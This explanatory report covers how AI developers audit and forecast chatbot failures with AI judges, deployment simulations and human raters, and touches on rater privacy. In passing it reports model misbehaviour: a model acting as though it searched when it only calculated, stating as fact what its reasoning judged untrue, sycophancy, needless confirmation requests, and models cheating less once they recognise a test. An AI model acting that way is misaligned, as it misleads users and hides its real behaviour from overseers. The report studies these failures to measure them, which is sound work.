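*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to audit past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data. The judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. They quote evidence for each diagnosis, and models group similar cases to reveal patterns. The judges work without a list of faults to look for, and OpenAI does not use the users' mood as a training target.

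Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. The method relies on people reacting when a reply lets them down, even if they don't know what went wrong. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which, and its code deleted the rows. A reader checking the reply beforehand could easily have missed the problem, but the user's dismay made it obvious. Another user, who had just felt a strong earthquake, asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and stuck to its answer when the user questioned it.

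Other faults showed up only over a whole conversation. ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with much the same offer to continue, each harmless by itself, when it could have taken the next step.

"Twice as likely" is a useful lead, but auditors who check only conversations where sentiment worsens could miss most violations. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the auditors would find 200 violations in the 10,000 they checked and miss 900 in the rest. Sheahan doesn't give the actual rates, so the real share of violations found could be higher or lower.

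The auditors would probably not have examined the kettle conversation, because the customer left it happy. Flattery is also hard to find this way, since it tends to improve a user's mood. Even some of the successes involved luck. The judges caught ChatGPT polishing a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common form of romance scam, because the message was full of distress. They might have missed the scam if the message had been cheerful.

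Sheahan tested the judges on a separate set of conversations, some from real use and others from people deliberately trying to provoke failures. The set contained more failures than ordinary traffic does. The judges scored each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared these scores with human experts' labels. GPT-5 came closest to the experts, followed by the older models o3 and o1. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less than using a stronger model. The stronger judges found more of the real problems without raising too many false alarms.

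The audit's judges also found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less likely to say something untrue, which matched what OpenAI already knew from users' complaints and its own tests. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so its judges are probably better now. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which describes its more recent practice, still warns that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour.

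### Checking a judge against people

A developer validates an AI judge by having people label a set of conversations and comparing its verdicts with theirs. This works only if the people's labels are right, which depends on who they are and what they know. Even if the labels are perfect, a judge can agree with nearly all of them and still be of little use when the failure it is meant to detect is rare.

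Suppose people label 10,000 of a shop's conversations and find that the chatbot invented a policy in 50 of them, a prevalence of 0.5%. An AI judge catches 80% of these failures but also flags 2% of the conversations that were fine.

| | People found an invented policy | People found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Judge passed it | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

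Recall is the share of real failures that the judge finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 40 out of 239, or about 17%, so about five out of six flags are false. The judge still agrees with people on 97.9% of all conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.5%.

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The judge's F1 score is 0.28. If half the conversations in the test set were failures, the same judge's precision would rise to about 98% and its F1 score to 0.88. Scores from a set with extra failures, such as the one Sheahan used, are good for comparing judges, but an auditor can't use them to determine how many flags in live traffic will be false.

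Low precision is manageable, because an employee spending thirty seconds on each conversation could read the 239 flagged ones in two hours. Reading all 10,000 would take about 83 hours. Missed failures are harder to find. The ten invented policies that the judge passed are spread among 9,761 conversations, so an employee would have to read nearly a thousand, on average, to find one. Anyone who wants to measure recall has to read some of these unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones don't include the failures the judge missed.

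The shop also can't use the number of flags as its failure rate. The judge flagged 2.39% of conversations, nearly five times the true figure. If the shop knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, it can correct for them:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 0.5%, which is the true failure rate. But when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the result. If the shop thought the false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, it would estimate a failure rate of 1.1%, more than twice the real one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, without modelling its error rates. Developers who use AI judges to forecast failures before a release face the same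 problem.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Adding more judges is an obvious way to catch one judge's mistakes. Amazon did this with AIDA, a chatbot that answers its employees' questions about topics such as leave and expenses. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three language models assess about 10,000 conversations and accepted any verdict that at least two shared. If all three disagreed, a person decided. Because three judges choosing between "success" and "failure" always produce a majority, the models' votes always determined whether a reply had failed, and people could settle only disagreements about why.

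Human reviewers agreed with the AIDA judges' labels in about 75% of cases. Piskala and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on unclear guidelines, which had also confused people. They admit that the method may understate hallucinations, because a fluent false answer can pass unless something else reveals the error.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests if its members tend to be wrong about the same replies. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

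effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen less than once.

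Paying for better judges doesn't necessarily stop them from making the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that both made many of the same mistakes, even when the researchers paid for each vendor's higher tier.

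AI judges can also make the same mistakes as the chatbots they rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When a model gave the same wrong answer the judge would have given, the judge marked it correct. Judges may also accept a model's claims about itself too readily. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

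Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of examples with trusted labels to find out which mistakes the AI judges share. People would write these labels, so the judges would still need people to write more than the principles.

### What the judge has in front of it

Judges make some mistakes because they lack information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that searched for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the researchers added the passages, the judge noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

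Across a larger set of answers like this, the best judge without the source material had an F1 score of 0.217, while a mid-range judge with it scored 0.336. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges kept 98% of the recall they had with all of it. Likewise, giving a judge of the kettle conversation the paragraph on refunds would help much more than using an expensive model.

Acting on an uninformed judge's advice can make a chatbot's answers worse. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of instructions the model followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, with no feedback, raised the share to 87%. This is an extreme case, but the result was almost as bad when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which might happen if a company kept its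 rules in the chatbot's standing instructions.

AI judges can also miss violations when they are given too many rules at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a reply that called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. The judge found a violation when asked only about the rule on regulated advice, but found none when the rule was part of the larger Model Spec. Nearly all such inconsistencies were in the lenient direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training them for consistency and making the rules clearer did. An auditor could also check important rules one at a time, though this would mean running the judge more often.

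A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its thinking, which leaves a judge less to read. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### What users know and judges miss

The person who received the reply may know something that neither the chatbot nor the judge does. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how useful that knowledge is. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, with answers from a strong model, and had a second model plant four kinds of error in the answers. For example, it might swap cause and effect, or delete a detail from a command so that the command wiped every user's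 account instead of only the inactive ones. The second model also wrote short, casual complaints like those a real user might type.

Two models, one large and one small, then tried to improve each of the 2,000 damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without. A complaint that explained the fix raised the share of errors corrected from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one. Just telling the large model that it was wrong raised its share by 3.4 percentage points.

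The researchers next asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. They focused on cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, so that one choice was correct. The judge picked the correct revision 54.6% of the time when the large model had written them and 80.8% of the time when the small model had, probably because errors too hard for the small model were still easy for a strong judge to see.

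Gemini could spot the planted errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical, choosing the original over the damaged version at least 96% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways. Those made without feedback had more changes to style, such as tone and formatting, and Gemini seems to have given these too much weight.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. When only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

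These last figures are much less certain than those for planted errors, because an AI judge also decided which revisions had solved the problem. The researchers compared its decisions with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.24 on the real conversations, so some of the apparent mistakes in choosing between revisions may have been correct choices. Real complaints also need sorting before a developer can use them. A model classified fewer than half as containing anything that would improve the answer for other people, since many only expressed personal taste, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

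On the planted errors, kappa was 0.81. The judge that decided whether a revision had fixed the problem was given the user's explanation, and it mostly agreed with people. A judge could do the same for the shop if it received the customer's complaint about her refused refund. But she will probably send that complaint to the returns desk, and the shop would have to link it to the chat.

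## Whether failures can be forecast before release

The kettle customer's complaint reaches the shop weeks after the chatbot promised her the money. If the shop had predicted the mistake before launch, it could have corrected the chatbot or sent refund questions to a clerk from the first day. Such a prediction might be that the chatbot will get something wrong, that it will invent refund policies, or that one conversation in 2,000 will contain an invented policy.

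It is safe to predict that any generative chatbot with enough customers will make some errors. That prediction is enough for people who want to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say, because a company that knows errors will happen can't call them unforeseeable. Developers who would rely on tests instead of reading each reply also need to know which errors to expect and how often, to decide whether the rate is low enough to launch. Supporters of AI judges need to know this too if they want to use them before a release as well as after it.

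Critics of ratings had warned of sycophancy well before OpenAI's April 2025 update, but the required launch tests produced no estimate of how often it would happen. A company that wants staff to read only some conversations also has to know what kind of failure to expect so it can choose which ones they should read.

### What a small test can rule out

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no invented policy. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is:

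(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If a chatbot completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could pass this test and still produce 1,000 failures a day. In general, after n conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure.

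Finding a few failures also leaves the rate uncertain. If three of the 3,000 conversations contained an invented policy, the best estimate would be 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

This arithmetic assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of what customers will ask, which questions made up by staff are not. A generative chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, as New York's MyCity chatbot did, so one good answer is weak evidence that later answers will be good. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave small open models 313 requests that a model ought to refuse. In their single most probable replies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama complied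 at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

The wording of a request also mattered. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request, the worst rephrasing raised the chance that Llama would comply from about one in seven million to one in 700.

### Forecasting the worst cases from a small sample

If testing millions of conversations is too expensive, a developer can try to extrapolate from a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their method starts by assigning each question an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show a particular failure. A single reply can only pass or fail, but the elicitation probability distinguishes a question that almost never produces the failure from one that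 produces it once in 500 tries.

Most of the danger often comes from the few questions most likely to cause a failure. The researchers therefore look at a tail quantile, Q(n), the failure probability that only one question in n reaches. For example, Q(1,000) is roughly the failure probability a company should expect from the worst of 1,000 questions.

The forecast depends on how Q(n) grows as n does. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

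score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

score of Q(n) = c + d × ln n

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions they expect after launch.

Suppose the shop measures 1,000 questions. One in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing an invented policy, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line is straight, −ln p falls by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a failure probability of about 0.56%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2.1%.

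Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from the worst question, but that forecast does not predict the total number of failures. They also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all questions, which can be high even when no single question is risky. If each of 100,000 questions had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests on each of 19 subjects, all seeking information a chatbot should withhold. They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict the worst case among 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some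 of the misses must have been very large.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it reassures a developer who ought to worry. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and more often too high. A simpler method, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that their overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

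Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any replies. That probability is a poor guide to how often a chatbot will promise a false refund, since it could word the promise in thousands of ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each question and searched them for a telltale word. Their forecasts of whether the worst question's failure probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

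Sampling that many replies takes a lot of computation, which Angell and colleagues reduce by altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it fails more often. They collect the copy's failures and then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy was 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain bad reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 replies to a question, they could estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, though only on 20 leading questions for each. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which a shop that rents a model from a developer doesn't have.

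Deliberately provoking failures is risky when a chatbot can take actions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this kind of sampling causes many failures during the test itself, which may be dangerous if they are severe. The paper proposes training agents so that their rare failures become easier to forecast.

All these methods estimate how often an already identified failure will happen. Jones and colleagues also assumed that customers would ask the same mix of questions as the testers did, and they never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test. ChatGPT's traffic would require a much larger extrapolation.

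### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has a more direct method for a company that already runs a popular chatbot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, picks a user's message at random from them, and deletes everything after it.
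2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, settles the grading instructions for each kind, and has an AI judge count the failures. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

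Developers can test a new model on questions that users put to the old one, so they don't have to guess what users will ask. If someone had asked ChatGPT last month whether a shop must refund a faulty kettle, the new model would receive the conversation up to that question, including the old model's earlier replies, and write its own answer. But an accurate forecast shows only that the judge counted about as many failures after release as predicted. A judge that overlooks half of all failures will do so both before and after release, so the forecast can be accurate even though both counts are too low.

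The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including harassment, encouraging emotional reliance and misreporting what a tool had returned. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail.

When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests did so in 7 of 13. Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. Those tests were too small to find any such failures in any of the models, so they could not detect that the real rate had changed. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a lower failure rate but the rate rose by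 two thirds.

Nine of the 13 cases came from launches that OpenAI studied afterwards, and only four came from GPT-5.4, for which the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results. The comparison also covers only the nine kinds of failure that the older tests measured. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect) between forecast and actual failure rates on a logarithmic scale, with the typical forecast off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming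 that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

### Where the simulation went wrong

Before seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the team registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than that simple assumption. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but it was not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66, when researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). It was closer for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which failures those will be.

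The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
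| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. For each of the last three failures, the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose.

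Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to the simulation's technical setup. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, which should have reproduced its real failure rates, but the rates differed. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main cause, a difference between how the simulation and the live product generated replies.

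The forecasts were also made less strictly in advance than OpenAI's public summary suggests. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and an improved set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Only the improved set beat the older tests by a statistically significant margin, and that margin narrowed after the team corrected errors in its comparison figures.

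Only one case provides evidence that simulation can reveal a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that launch. They found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real conversations. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice any that affected more than about 1 reply in 35,000, if the audit catches every failure that appears at least ten times.

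Rarer failures mostly can't be forecast. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. If a new model would gradually flatter a user into a bad decision over 30 messages, the replay shows only one reply from it, in a conversation the old model conducted. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they still list the single reply as a limitation.

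OpenAI left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and everything that reaches its models through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. The kettle shop's chatbot would probably use the API, so the forecasts don't cover it. They also cover ordinary hallucinations poorly. Most of the invented facts OpenAI counted were ones the model's own reasoning had treated as untrue, and a simple mistake about the ninety-day policy would not fit that definition.

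### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations.

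Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still useful. Williams and colleagues report that they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving tools and longer tasks as for other failures. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and three percent contained only a greeting.

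Public data does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They are also unsure whether the agreement means that ordinary chats reveal serious risks, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

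### Models that recognise a test

Any forecast from a test assumes that the model will behave the same way with customers, and that becomes doubtful if the model can tell the difference. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as a subtraction:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in real use

In one example, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and its developer concludes that the real rate is below 10%. If the model recognises the tests and this lowers the measured rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

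This most weakens predictions of how often a failure will happen. If a chatbot invents a refund policy in a test, the shop still knows that it can do so. But the test is weaker evidence of how often it will, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be completely wrong.

Models now recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 99–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This difference is the best argument for replaying real conversations, though the argument may weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with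 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

OpenAI checked whether recognising tests could explain Astra's good results. Astra had about half as many serious violations as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was just as large among tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. That is reassuring, but the check covers only what the models wrote, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

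Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In one small experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study, which found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested from open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

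Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings while doing coding work. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the test and real cases were only approximately matched. A model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. A shop's chatbot might similarly mistake a test about faulty kettles for a test of resisting refund fraud, and reject a valid claim.

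A developer can't correct its forecasts for test awareness without knowing the size and direction of its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for recent models, but that the company gave little indication of how those choices changed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way.

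Reported percentages for test awareness also need careful interpretation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. Most of the evidence also comes from coding and deception tests, where the setup is often obviously artificial. A question about a broken kettle is much easier to make realistic, especially if a customer wrote it.

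### What a shop or an airline can do

A shop launching its first chatbot has no old chatbot conversations to replay, and public ones, such as those in WildChat, won't help much because they aren't about its returns policy. But it probably has years of customer emails. It can give the new chatbot 3,000 of them, with the staff's replies removed, and have a clerk check the answers against the policy. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours. The clerk could also check the original staff replies, to see whether the chatbot makes more mistakes than the staff do. Emails tend to be longer and more formal than chat messages, so they would be an imperfect substitute.

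The limits of small tests matter less for a small business. If the chatbot passes all 3,000, the shop can be fairly confident that it invents policies in no more than about 1 in 1,000 conversations of that kind. At 200 conversations a day, that means at most one invented policy every five days on average. The shop may accept that rate, or have a clerk handle refund questions anyway.

An airline has more traffic and more rare but very important questions. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 concerns bereavement fares. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would probably include none. The airline would do better to collect 300 bereavement questions and test those separately. If the chatbot answered them all correctly, its error rate on such questions would be below about 1%, so fewer than 1 in 500,000 of all conversations would contain a wrong bereavement answer. Establishing the same limit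 by random sampling would take 1.5 million conversations. Targeted testing works only for failures that someone at the airline has thought of, and the 300 questions need to resemble what grieving customers write.

Either company could also begin with a trial in which staff approve every draft before it goes out and count how often they have to correct one. Customers would be asking real questions, so little in the conversations would indicate a test, and staff would stop many mistakes from reaching them. The shop would have 3,000 conversations after 15 days. Jones and colleagues suggest small trials for the same reason, and propose repeating the forecast after launch as more questions come in.

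If the chatbot and its customers stay much the same, last month's failure rate is a reasonable forecast of next month's, judging by how well that assumption worked for GPT-5.4. The forecast is less reliable than it sounds, because Williams and colleagues found that many failure rates changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. It is least reliable after an update, as DPD discovered, and the company may not control when updates happen. A shop that keeps its 3,000 emails can rerun them whenever the developer replaces the model or the shop changes its returns policy.

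## How reliable raters are and whose standard they apply

The clerk who checks those 3,000 test answers knows the shop and has its returns policy open. Raters who score replies for a general assistant rarely know the user, may not know the subject, and follow guidelines that other people wrote. They can misjudge a reply because they are rushed, lack the knowledge to assess it, or are cheating. Better raters would make fewer of these mistakes. But even raters who follow the guidelines faithfully can teach the chatbot to reply in ways many users would object to, because people want different things from it and someone has to choose which standard the raters apply.

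### Inside Project Lily

The fullest recent account of rating work is Cox's reporting on Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for scoring replies from real ChatGPT conversations. Cox draws on leaked instructions, real prompts and an anonymous person who works with them.

A reviewer who opens a conversation sees a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes includes where the user may live. The reviewer has to summarise the user's aim, score several versions of the reply from one to seven, and explain what is wrong with them.

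The guidance tells reviewers to mark down flattery, patronising tones, emojis, stock AI phrasing and any suggestion that ChatGPT has a life of its own. According to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef". If a tenant asks for help with a letter about a damp bedroom, a reply that simply drafts the letter should score higher than one that first admires how clearly she has described the problem, or one that says "I know what that's like".

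A careful reader can judge most of this from the text alone, without visiting the tenant's flat. But because the project checks facts only for obvious mistakes, a letter that cited the wrong housing law in a restrained, professional tone could still score well.

The firm Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, an AI-training company, handles their pay. One contractor told Cox that the work pays more than $50 an hour and is largely repetitive, and that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. The leaked documents support the description of the task, but this contractor is the only source for the complaint about contradictions.

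The complaint, if accurate, matters for training because when guidelines change, a reward model may learn from one reviewer who ignored emojis in May and another who penalised them in June. Nie and colleagues found that Meta could add new ratings for its AI characters to old ones without the batches conflicting, and they credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

### What reviewers learn about users

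Reviewers don't see usernames, and before they read a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a program called Privacy Filter. The program looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and replaces each with a label. OpenAI reports that, on a standard test, the public version found 98% of the details it should have masked, and 94% of what it masked needed masking.

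People often reveal several personal details in one conversation. If the filter independently missed one detail in fifty, a conversation containing ten would have an 18% chance of reaching the reviewer with at least one intact. OpenAI uses a specially adapted version internally, so its actual miss rate may be lower or higher. The company also warns that the program is not an anonymisation tool and can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short texts.

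Removing names does not always hide who a user is. If she says she is the only midwife on a small island and describes the colleague she is in love with, anyone who knows the island can identify her. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that the filter can miss content whose personal significance depends on context. In some of the conversations Cox reviewed, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

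Cox also asked OpenAI where it had told users that contractors might read their chats. The company did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a page stating that people may review content to improve its models. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI's current help page lists model improvement as one of four reasons staff and outside contractors may see users' content. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users were likely to look, and the person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew about it.

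European law may require companies to give users more notice. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. On her reading, the duty applies whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. That leaves open whether a help page gives enough notice.

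Consumer accounts allow this use by default, but users can switch it off in the settings. Earlier conversations remain eligible for review even after a user does so. Temporary chats are exempt. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for legal or security reasons.

Other companies have different rules on what reviewers can see. Anthropic told Cox that it reviews a user's conversations only if they have switched on a setting to help improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some.

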